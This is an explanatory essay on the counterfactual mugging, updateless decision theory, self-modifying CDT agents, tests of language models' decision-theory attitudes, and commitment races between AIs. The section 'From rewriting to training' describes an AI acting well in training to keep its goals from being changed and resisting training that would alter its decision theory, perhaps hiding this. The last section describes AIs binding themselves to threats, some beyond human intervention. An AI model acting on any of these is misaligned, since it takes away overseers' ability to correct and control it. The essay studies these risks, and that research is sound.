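# Counterfactual mugging and updatelessness in AI agent design and multi-agent strategy

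## The counterfactual mugging and the policy a designer would choose

The counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory. An agent can profit only if it is the kind of agent that hands over money when asked, but by the time it is asked, it can no longer gain anything by doing so. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members were discussing how an artificial intelligence should make decisions. AI researchers have kept using it because developers settle how a system will decide before it meets any particular situation, and other parties may be able to read, run or predict the program. Should such a system act on what it now knows, or on the plan that looked best beforehand? The mugging is about the simplest case in which these two approaches lead to different choices.

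### Nesov's bet

Omega, the usual name for an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the rules and asks for the money. In Nesov's version, the agent knew nothing of the game until this moment and will never meet Omega again, so it can't recover the $100 through a good reputation or a second round.

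Now go back to before the toss and compare two policies, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

After the toss, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. The $10,000 belonged to a toss that did not happen.

Omega need not be infallible for this conflict to arise. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability p, whichever kind of agent it faces. A payer then collects the prize on heads with probability p, while a refuser collects it through Omega's mistake with probability 1 − p:

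- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × p × $10,000 = $5,000p − $50
- Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − p) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000p

Paying is the better policy when $10,000p exceeds $5,050, or p exceeds 50.5%, so Omega only has to predict slightly better than chance. At 90% accuracy, paying is worth $4,450 on average and refusing is worth $500. If Omega's accuracy differs between payers and refusers, paying is better when Omega is more likely to predict payment from a payer than from a refuser by more than the ratio of the price to the prize, which here is one percentage point.

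The set-up can look like a trick, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent card game with no mugger. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows how Alice plays, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she holds a low card, she does best to show it, since p drops to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer from her silence that a card is high, and she loses a full dollar. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. The better policy therefore requires her to accept an avoidable 25-cent loss when she holds a low card, because the same policy would have reduced her loss if she had drawn a high one.

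### Why the two standard theories refuse

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), is the theory that one should choose the action on which, taken as evidence, the expected outcome is best. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes both with a single formula for the expected utility of an act a:

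EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) · u(w)

The sum runs over the possible worlds w, u(w) is how much the agent values w, and cr(w : a) is its credence in w given the act a. An EDT agent treats this credence as an ordinary conditional probability, while a CDT agent treats it as the credence that w would come about if it did a.

The two readings lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem. A nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in the first of two boxes if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The second box always holds a thousand dollars. Taking only the first box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so an EDT agent does that. A CDT agent takes both boxes because its choice can't change what the predictor has already put in them.

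In the counterfactual mugging, the difference between CDT and EDT disappears. On tails nobody gets the $10,000, whether or not they pay, so paying neither causes a prize nor gives evidence of one. Both agents value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, so both refuse. The exception is that if Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation, the agent might wonder whether it is the simulation, in which case paying would bring real money to someone. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) notes that CDT and EDT agents who reason this way can end up paying, but the standard discussion sets this possibility aside.

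Both agents would favor paying if they were asked in advance. Nesov imagines a contract under which the agent forfeits $1,000 to a third party if it fails to pay Omega. Once the agent has signed, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so even an agent that considers only its present situation pays. Signing is a precommitment, a step that binds the agent's later choice. An agent that expects to refuse without such a contract gains $4,950 on average by signing one, so it should be willing to pay any smaller amount for the contract.

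The offer has to come early enough. In the wiki entry, Omega scans the agent at some point before the toss. A CDT agent that gets the offer before the scan will sign, because the scan will then pick up the commitment. After the scan it will not sign, even if the coin hasn't landed, because nothing it does can change the prediction. An EDT agent will sign at any time before it learns how the coin fell, provided it regards its choice as correlated with the simulated one.

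So both agents can foresee that they will choose in a way they now disapprove of, and both have a motive to replace the procedure that makes them do it. A decision procedure is reflectively stable if an agent using it would not choose to replace it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call CDT "unstable under reflection" and find a similar fault in EDT. (The procedure that a CDT agent would install in its own place goes by the name of Son-of-CDT.)

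Not every wish to bind oneself counts against a decision theory. Meacham gives the example of an agent who knows that a coin landed heads and also knows that she will forget this before she can bet on it. She would like to bind herself to bet on heads, but the problem is her memory, not her decision theory. Meacham therefore tests a theory only on agents who expect to revise their beliefs correctly, keep the same values and follow the theory. The agent in the counterfactual mugging meets these conditions, because it forgets nothing, wants what it always wanted and only learns a true fact about a coin.

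### Choosing a policy from the prior

CDT and EDT are both updateful: the agent first takes its observation into account and then looks for the best act. In symbols, with U for utility and E for expectation:

- Updateful rule: on observing o, take the action a that maximises E[U | a, o].
- Updateless rule: find the policy π that maximises E[U | π]; then, on observing o, take the action π(o).

An updateful agent conditions its expectation on the observation o and chooses the best action given what it has seen. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, meaning the probabilities it assigned before it saw anything, and uses o only to look up which action to take under that policy.

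In the mugging, o is "the coin fell tails and Omega is asking". The updateful agent compares E[U | pay, tails] = −$100 with E[U | refuse, tails] = $0 and refuses. The updateless agent compares E[U | pay on tails] = $4,950 with E[U | refuse on tails] = $0 and chooses the policy of paying on tails, so it pays when it observes tails.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed the original version of what others named updateless decision theory, which he later repaired. The first version did not update on the observation but still chose one action at a time. In the wiki entry's example of what can go wrong, an agent sees one side of a coin and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent that picks each answer separately may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect that it would have chosen $10 on seeing the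 other side, while an agent that picks both answers together takes the $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the repaired algorithm, in which the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, then applies the best mapping from then on.

An updateless agent still uses evidence. In one of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white, and an agent is scored on how accurately it states the probability that each ball will be red. The best policy is to answer with the share of red balls left in the urn, which is what ordinary updating gives. Soares and Fallenstein point out that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy, except when something else in the world depends on what the agent would have done had it observed something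 different. They also give a general argument for choosing among policies, which is that an agent that does so can always pick the policy of conditioning on everything, while an agent that conditions on everything cannot always imitate the best policy. This argument holds if policies are judged by the prior, but the two sides disagree about whether they should be.

Whether paying is the better policy depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only while q stays below about 33%. Other commenters replied that an agent facing Omega has no more reason to suspect that No-mega exists than to suspect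 a predictor that rewards payers. That seems a fair reply for most priors, but it still relies on the prior, and an updateless agent with a strange prior will do strange things.

### The programmer's position

Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm and to consider what that algorithm should be, rather than what a person should do on meeting Omega. The algorithm is a program S that takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input X and returns an output. Dai modelled the mugging as a larger program that depends on S in two places. It calls S when Omega asks for the money, and it uses Omega's prediction of S when the coin lands the other way. If the prediction is accurate, S's output in the first case determines what happens in the second. Whoever writes S therefore chooses what happens in both cases before the coin is tossed.

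This standpoint is a little artificial for humans, since nobody wrote our dispositions, but it is the ordinary one for software. Predicting software also doesn't require an Omega, because a copy of the source code is enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that trades on the stock market and a researcher who has obtained its code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI wires the researcher $100 million within a day, and will release it only if fairly sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent compares $100 million with $150 million and pays. The researcher can see this in the code and therefore releases the virus. An agent programmed to refuse never receives the demand. Even a programmer who follows CDT would, before the code leaks, choose to build the agent that refuses.

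Copying has a similar effect. When two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, yet two CDT agents defect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI faces a problem of this kind even when its programmers can predict its choice with only 90% accuracy.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the outside standpoint precise by imagining a policy-maker who chooses which theory a whole population follows and scores each theory by the average utility that results. In Newcomb's problem, EDT beats CDT if adopting it shifts the prediction by more than the small sum divided by the large one, and loses if the shift is smaller. Sjölander does not discuss the mugging, but the one-percentage-point condition above has the same form. A designer therefore has to ask whether the predictor is responding to the code,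 because rewriting the code would not change a prediction based on something else, such as the maker's name or the agent's past record.

### Whether the agent that pays is rational

One can accept this case for building an agent that pays and still hold that the agent acts irrationally when it pays. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) argues this way against functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. FDT agents refuse to pay blackmailers. But suppose a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin, with no chance of a repeat. Schwarz says that of course you should pay, and that it is irrelevant that people who refuse seldom receive such threats: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same argument applies to the mugging, because an agent who is asked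 to pay can no longer receive the $10,000.

Decision theorists have long accepted that being irrational can be an advantage. Schwarz therefore separates the question of which decision rule is rational from the question of which one an engineer should build in, which depends on the agent's environment. If somebody punishes FDT agents, a sensible engineer will not build one. Schwarz also suggests that an engineer could get the useful behaviour by keeping CDT and changing what the agent wants. A proud or vengeful CDT agent also turns blackmailers away. This approach works well for blackmail but less well for the mugging, where the designer would have to give the agent a desire to pay honest predictors after losing a toss, and then another desire for the next puzzle.

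*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes a compromise along these lines. It leaves the word "rational" to academic decision theory and uses "commitment theory" for the study of how to bind one's future self to acts that will then be irrational. The post adapts a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill to show how much such a commitment can demand. You must choose between two boxes, and choosing the right-hand one makes a mess that takes a few hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected you to choose the right-hand one. You can see the bomb. If you had thought the risk worth taking beforehand, you would have committed to choosing the left-hand box, and keeping that commitment now means burning to death to avoid the cleaning.

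Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* contrasts the mugging with problems in which an agent that sticks to its earlier plan is better off in the situation it is in. In the mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, which the agent asked for $100 no longer believes in, and the claim that paying has the higher value "depends entirely on one's prior". Defenders of paying often answer with a symmetrical version, described in the wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Updateless agents finish $9,900 ahead on either toss, and updateful agents get nothing. This is a good argument for caring about what one would have done, but it does not settle the original case, in which the agent who sees tails ends up poorer.

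The more serious reply returns to stability. Whatever one decides to call rational, a procedure looks defective as a guide to action if its users regularly want to be rid of it only because they are about to learn something true. In academic philosophy this is a dispute about binding. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed cases such as Satan's Apple, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the rest, taking one more piece is a gain, so she takes them all and finishes at −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number, standard decision theory would recommend doing so. They concluded that the theory is sound and that Eve merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham calls the underlying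 idea the Binding Principle, which holds that bad results that arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves do not count against a theory. The principle would equally excuse refusing to pay in the counterfactual mugging, since Nesov's agent never had the chance to bind itself.

Meacham rejects the principle. To say that Eve would do fine if she could bind herself is to say that she would do fine in some other situation. The excuse might stand if no rule could help an agent who lacks the ability, but Meacham writes one down. Let ic and iu be the agent's initial credences and utilities, and let CS be the proposition that the agent follows a given comprehensive strategy, one that covers every decision problem it might face:

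CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w)

The agent should take the action prescribed by the highest-scoring strategy, which is the updateless rule written in a philosopher's notation. In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing willpower or an actual promise.

One objection to paying is that it is unreasonable to act on initial credences instead of current ones. Meacham thinks this objection is hard to state without begging the question, because if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by one's current credences, the objection assumes the theory in dispute. That seems correct, but defenders of paying have a similar problem, because they cannot appeal to a policy's value before the toss without assuming that the earlier standpoint has authority over the later one. The stability argument is better because it holds CDT and EDT to a standard that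 their own users apply whenever someone offers them a contract in time. However, it applies only when an agent's wish to replace its decision theory comes from its own normal learning, since any procedure will look bad to its users if somebody threatens to punish them for using it.

Meacham does not present the new rule as a clear winner, and it has awkward results of its own. On its evidential reading, an agent playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes takes only the first box even after seeing what both contain. The rule also implies that an alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation should still go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Another difficulty is that the term "initial credences" is unclear. It could mean the first credences the agent actually had, or the ones it ought to have had with no evidence. A programmer has to choose one of these definitions,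 or another, and write it into the code.

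## What a self-modifying agent turns into, and whether AI would become updateless

A programmer might hope to avoid this choice by building a capable CDT agent and letting it improve its own decision procedure. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, an introductory blog post, claims that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on CDT would soon rewrite itself to stop using it. Soares and Fallenstein agree, but show that the rewritten agent would still have a serious weakness.

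### Before and after the copy

Their example is a CDT agent that is about to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation again scores 2 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector scores 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Events run in this order:

- t=1: The agent may rewrite its own code.
- t=2: Someone copies the agent.
- t=3: Each of the two agents may rewrite its own code.
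- t=4: They play, without communicating.

At t=4, a CDT agent treats the other player's choice as fixed. If it thinks the other player will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by one point whatever p is, so both agents defect and score 1.

At t=1 the agent has not been copied yet. The copy will get whatever code the agent leaves in place, so if the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, it causes the copy to cooperate too. The agent compares a score of 2 with a score of 1 and makes the change. If it does not rewrite itself then, it will not do so at t=3 either. By that point the two agents run the same code and will reach the same decision about rewriting it, but neither decision causes the other. Each agent again compares 2p with 2p + 1 and leaves its code alone.

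The agent wants the same thing at both times, but it can cause less as time passes. A CDT agent can foresee this and will try to prevent it. When it gets the chance, at some time t, it installs a procedure called Son-of-CDT, which always takes the action that causal reasoning at t would have judged best.

The general result is that the successor does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after the rewrite and badly in those that began before it. In these problems, something such as a prediction depends on how the agent decides but isn't caused by its act. If a predictor examines the agent after the rewrite, the rewrite affects the prediction, so the agent counts the benefit of a favorable prediction. If the predictor worked from the earlier code, the agent treats the prediction as settled and counts only what the successor would lose by acting in the way the predictor rewards.

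The Arbital entry *Son of CDT* adds that the cutoff depends on where the predictor got its information. Suppose Omega studied only the old CDT agent, worked out which successor it would write, and predicted that successor's choice in Newcomb's problem. The successor still takes both boxes, however accurate the prediction. Any agents the successor writes keep the original cutoff, so more rounds of self-improvement do not fix the problem.

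Suppose an agent facing the counterfactual mugging rewrites itself on Monday. If Omega will examine the new code on Tuesday and then toss the coin, the agent expects a policy of paying to gain $4,950 on average, so it writes a successor that hands over the $100 on tails. If Omega instead predicted from a copy of Sunday's code, paying on tails would cost $50 on average without changing what happens on heads, so the successor refuses. Omega can foresee that refusal from Sunday's code, so it pays nothing on heads either.

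Son-of-CDT is therefore only partly updateless. Its prior is whatever the agent believed on Monday, so an agent that already knew on Monday that the coin had landed tails would not install a policy of paying.

### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use the name Counterfactual Blackmail for the case of the stock-trading AI that must pay $100 million or lose $150 million to a virus. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code will make itself refuse to pay, and so escapes the threat.

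In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code, and the agent knows this. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. The researcher knows about this chance and must predict from the original code whether the agent will take it. Without payment, the researcher would also lose $150 million, and so releases the virus only when confident of being paid. An agent that would rewrite itself to refuse is therefore safe.

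A CDT agent declines the repair. It treats the researcher's forecast as fixed, which gives it these outcomes to compare:

| | Researcher expects refusal | Researcher expects payment |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the repair | $0 | −$150 million |
| Decline the repair | $0 | −$100 million |

By this reckoning, the repair never helps, and it costs $50 million if the researcher expects payment. If q is the agent's probability that the researcher expects payment, the agent values avoiding the repair at q × $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein note that q could consistently be 1, in which case the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the repair. It would then also pay the blackmailer $100 million, losing $149 million in total, while an agent that accepted the repair would lose nothing.

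Offering the repair earlier doesn't help, because even before anyone steals the code, a CDT agent assumes it can't control what a second instance of its original program would do. For a modern AI company, the closest equivalent of the original code would be an old set of model weights, which a thief could keep long after the company had retrained the model.

Policy selection alone does not solve this problem either. An updateless version of CDT refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the second instance as independent. It would refuse there too only if it treated the second instance's choice as its own, as an FDT agent would. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a separate component of updateless decision theory, and they had no fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

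### Disputes about the successor

A CDT agent would not simply install FDT, even though an FDT successor would collect more money from predictors, because a CDT agent counts only the gains that the handover causes. It counts the successor's winnings if Omega makes a new prediction after the handover, but not if Omega relies on a prediction made before it.

The successor's form therefore depends on the situations the agent expects to face. An agent that expected nobody to consult its old code would have no reason to prefer Son-of-CDT to FDT, and might install whichever was easier to write. An agent that expected a large reward for choosing options in alphabetical order would install that rule. Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, makes a similar point on behalf of CDT's defenders, that if Omega pays millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, it may be worth acquiring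 the belief, even though it would still be false. The standard description of Son-of-CDT assumes that the world rewards agents for what they do or would do, and not for which theory they follow.

A CDT agent might also do well in some of these problems without rewriting itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that an agent in Newcomb's problem may be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the agent assigns this a probability s and cares about the money the real agent receives. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is not, so one box is better when s × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − s) × $1,000, or when s exceeds about 0.1%. This argument helps less against a blackmailer who can draw conclusions from the agent's code without running it.

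Commenters on Carlsmith's essay disagree about whether Son-of-CDT is defective. dxu considers its behaviour hardly sane and says that a CDT agent starts with "too dumb of a prior for even self-modification to save it". Nesov, in reply, suggests viewing a CDT agent as one that gradually stops caring about whatever lies outside its causal future. Self-modification stops its concerns from narrowing further, but the agent doesn't want to recover the ones it has already lost, so on this view its successor does exactly what it wanted.

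Caspar Oesterheld, a decision theorist, has argued that there is no agreed measure for ranking decision theories, even on a single problem. Choosing a measure may be as hard as choosing a theory, because each plausible measure tends to favour a matching theory. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave far richer on average, but this compares agents who face differently filled boxes. Carlsmith describes a friend who can see into the closed box and who, whatever is in it, would tell you that taking both boxes leaves you richer. This compares acts with the contents held fixed. A defender of CDT can make the same kind of comparison in Retro Blackmail and say that the agent made the best of a bad situation.

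*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a schema for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which it appears to lose to some other theory. One could respond that agents with different theories don't face equivalent problems, but this would also change how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem.

A CDT agent therefore need not accept that its successor fails. But the original code is an effect of the designer's actions, so even a designer who follows CDT will prefer an agent that resists Retro Blackmail.

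### From rewriting to training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares and Fallenstein worked, has said that CDT evolves into "a weirder system", Son-of-CDT, rather than into FDT. He compares decision theories with goals, in that an AI may not acquire the ones its designers wanted merely by becoming more capable.

AI safety researchers already worried that an AI with long-term goals might behave well during training so that its developers would not change those goals. In September 2025, one of them pointed out that the same argument applies to decision theories. An AI has a reason to resist training if it expects to end up with a decision theory that would serve its goals less well, judged by its current one, even if the developers don't object to the goals. The agent that pays $49 million to avoid a repair is an extreme example.

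This motive is narrow. A CDT agent would welcome training that made it cooperate with future copies, and would object only to changes that made it act on correlations from before the training. The reasoning is also more complicated than ordinary goal-guarding, so it would probably appear later in training, if at all, when the AI might be better at hiding it.

Cooper and others have argued that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. An AI with mistaken beliefs about chemistry will get results it can recognise as bad, but an AI that pays the retro-blackmailer gets the result its own theory ranks as the best available, so experience gives it no comparable reason to change. The Manifund proposal *acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, which seeks funding for work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warns that the decision theory future AIs end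 up with may depend on the path their development takes, and argues against leaving the problem to later researchers with AI assistance.

A designer could instead start with an updateless agent and try to keep it that way. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

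It is also doubtful that real systems start from CDT. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it reasons as EDT recommends and can cooperate with a copy. Agents could be similar because they share an origin, such as the same base model. The paper offers these agents as a theoretical model of current systems built on foundation models, which also predict actions and observations together. However, this is a mathematical argument about idealised agents, and later training may make a real model reason differently.

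An EDT agent has its own reasons to rewrite itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail, an agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is real sends a demand for $100 million in two cases: there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is one and the agent will refuse. On receiving the demand, an EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Before any message arrives, the two policies have these expected losses:

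- Pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

The agent would therefore bind itself to refuse. It would also accept the repair in Retro Blackmail, because accepting is evidence that the researcher foresaw that it would. But rewriting itself makes the agent updateless only about what it hasn't yet learned, so an EDT agent that already knows the coin fell tails will still refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

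### Tests of language models

DTBench is the main test of how language models reason about such problems. It grew out of a question set that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about Newcomblike problems, and random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 have no agreed answers and measure a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box.

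*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the benchmark's capability questions correctly. The benchmark's makers also found that more capable models tend to side against CDT on the attitude questions, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the models they tested, but they do not know why.

*every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal test of leading models from early 2026, adds the Smoking Lesion, in which a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes but smoking itself is harmless. The models took one box and chose to smoke. CDT recommends taking both boxes and smoking, while EDT, on the usual reading, recommends taking one box and not smoking. FDT recommends what the models chose, though the models may have learned the favoured answers to these famous puzzles from their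 training text.

Training can shift these attitudes. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, experimenters gave Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0, while a lone defector earned 2 and the other player lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

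This scoring favours defection even though all the answers come from one model. If 8 of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages −0.07 points, while each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages 1.07. The training compares answers with everyone else's choice held fixed, which is how a CDT agent compares its options.

After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training. The experimenters chose a simple set-up to show the effect cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that companies train their models directly on such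 games. Ordinary multi-agent training might have a weaker effect of the same kind, and other training might cancel it.

None of these results tests updatelessness well. DTBench's attitude scores record whether an answer agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither, so an updateful EDT agent and an updateless agent can often get the same score. In the counterfactual mugging, where EDT and CDT both refuse, a model that paid would count as agreeing with neither.

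*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of whether signs of similarity lead models to cooperate, includes one sample question that comes closer. Alice is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the model must say whether she should wear a sleep mask. An EDT agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million has reason to wear the mask, while an updateless agent doesn't need it because it would take one box even after looking. But this is a capability question, so a correct answer shows only that the model can work out the case, not that it would itself decide updatelessly.

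The Kimi experimenters also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory they prefer, and each named FDT in all 100 samples. These answers are evidence of what the models endorse in discussion. A more direct test would present a model with the counterfactual mugging when something it is trying to obtain is at stake. The model would answer once before the toss and again after learning that the coin fell tails, to see whether its answer changed.

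## Commitment races and whether an AI should stop updating

In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the AI that refuses blackmail does well because the researcher reads its code before deciding whether to release the virus. Suppose instead that the blackmailer is another AI that has already committed to releasing the virus unless it gets the money, regardless of the first AI's code. If the first AI still refuses, each loses $150 million. Each would have done better if the other had taken its commitment into account in time, so each has a reason to commit early.

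### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post by a researcher on AI risk, sets out where this motive leads. It concerns agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. The argument has five steps:

1. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment. If the other driver in a game of Chicken has thrown away the steering wheel, swerving is the better of the two outcomes left.
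2. The same agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
3. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control what a later one does, so each gains by being first.
4. Each would also gain by learning more before it commits, but the advantage of being first makes it stop too soon.
5. Agents that commit early do so in ignorance of one another, and their commitments may be incompatible.

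Reputation weakens the first step. A child may refuse to hand over lunch money because giving in would invite more bullying. Kokotajlo replies that the stakes are sometimes too high, or reputation too weak, for this to matter. He also cites the folk theorem, a game theory result that very unequal outcomes can be stable even among agents that meet repeatedly.

Which agent moves "first" depends on how much each knew about the others when it committed, not on clock time. An AI built in 2040 can move first against one built in 2030 if the newer AI settles its demands without considering the older one, while the older AI predicts the newer one's demands before settling its own.

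An updateless agent has a policy for responding to everything it might observe, including every threat, so becoming updateless means making many commitments at once, as a CDT agent does when it installs Son-of-CDT. No real agent can work out everything that follows from what it knows, so it must decide how long to think about game theory and other agents' programs before it fixes its policy. Kokotajlo expects the pressure to commit early to be greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that never make contact reach agreements by predicting one another. An agent can't bluff there, because the others are responding to its reasoning.

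### A game of Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each scores 0. If one swerves, it scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither does, they crash and each scores −10. Suppose that a driver swerves unless it has committed to going straight, and that each driver gives a 5% chance that the other has already committed. Their options are worth:

- Commit: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45
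- Wait: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05

Both commit, and they crash.

More generally, let q be the probability that the other driver will go straight whatever happens. Committing is worth 1 − 11q and waiting is worth −q, so committing is better while q is below 10%. If the payoff from a crash were −1,000 instead of −10, the threshold would fall to 0.1%. Higher stakes should therefore make agents more cautious, but they also make a mistaken estimate of q more harmful.

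Here the estimate of 5% is badly wrong, since both drivers are certain to commit. A driver that thinks one step further will realise that the other has probably committed, so its best reply is to swerve and lose 1. But if the other driver can predict this reasoning, it has even more reason to commit.

Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. In one equilibrium of this game, each driver commits with 10% probability, so they crash in about one game in a hundred. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, doubts that bargaining AIs would form expectations that match each other's actual strategies. DiGiovanni points out that an agent that learns enough to predict its opponent may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for itself,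 so it has a reason to commit while still uncertain. The opponent's past behaviour may also be a poor guide, because it comes from lower-stakes dealings and the opponent has kept learning since.

Commitment races can lead to war even when no agent is trying to exploit another. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet many years later.

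For example, suppose two AIs are dividing $100, of which the second can use at most $60. The Nash solution gives them $50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $62.50 and the second $37.50. If the first AI insists on Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second on Nash, they demand a total of $112.50, and each considers the other a bully.

### Would advanced AIs avoid the race?

An advanced AI might not foresee this outcome in time to make a more sensible commitment. Kokotajlo argues that it may have to choose its commitments before it is wise enough to choose well, because the advantage goes to those that commit early. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to do it. When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that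 he couldn't truly commit either.

A conditional commitment might be more sensible, such as demanding 60% unless the other side has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni explains why this can fail even when two AIs, Alice and Bob, can verify each other's programs. If Bob looks at Alice's program before choosing his own, Alice has a reason to include a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first. If Bob chooses without looking but has his program lower its demand whenever the two demands conflict, Alice has a reason to demand more from programs of that type. Bob may then prefer an unconditional demand and accept some risk of conflict. DiGiovanni claims only that conditional commitments don't rule out such conflict, not that it is inevitable.

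Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can bind itself by altering its code, can more easily convince others that it has done so, and may be harder to retaliate against. It may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to live among powerful agents that punish weakness. And people do fight, especially where no authority can restrain them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that being able to make binding commitments would help AI agents trust one another but would also make their threats credible. Some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to the AI.

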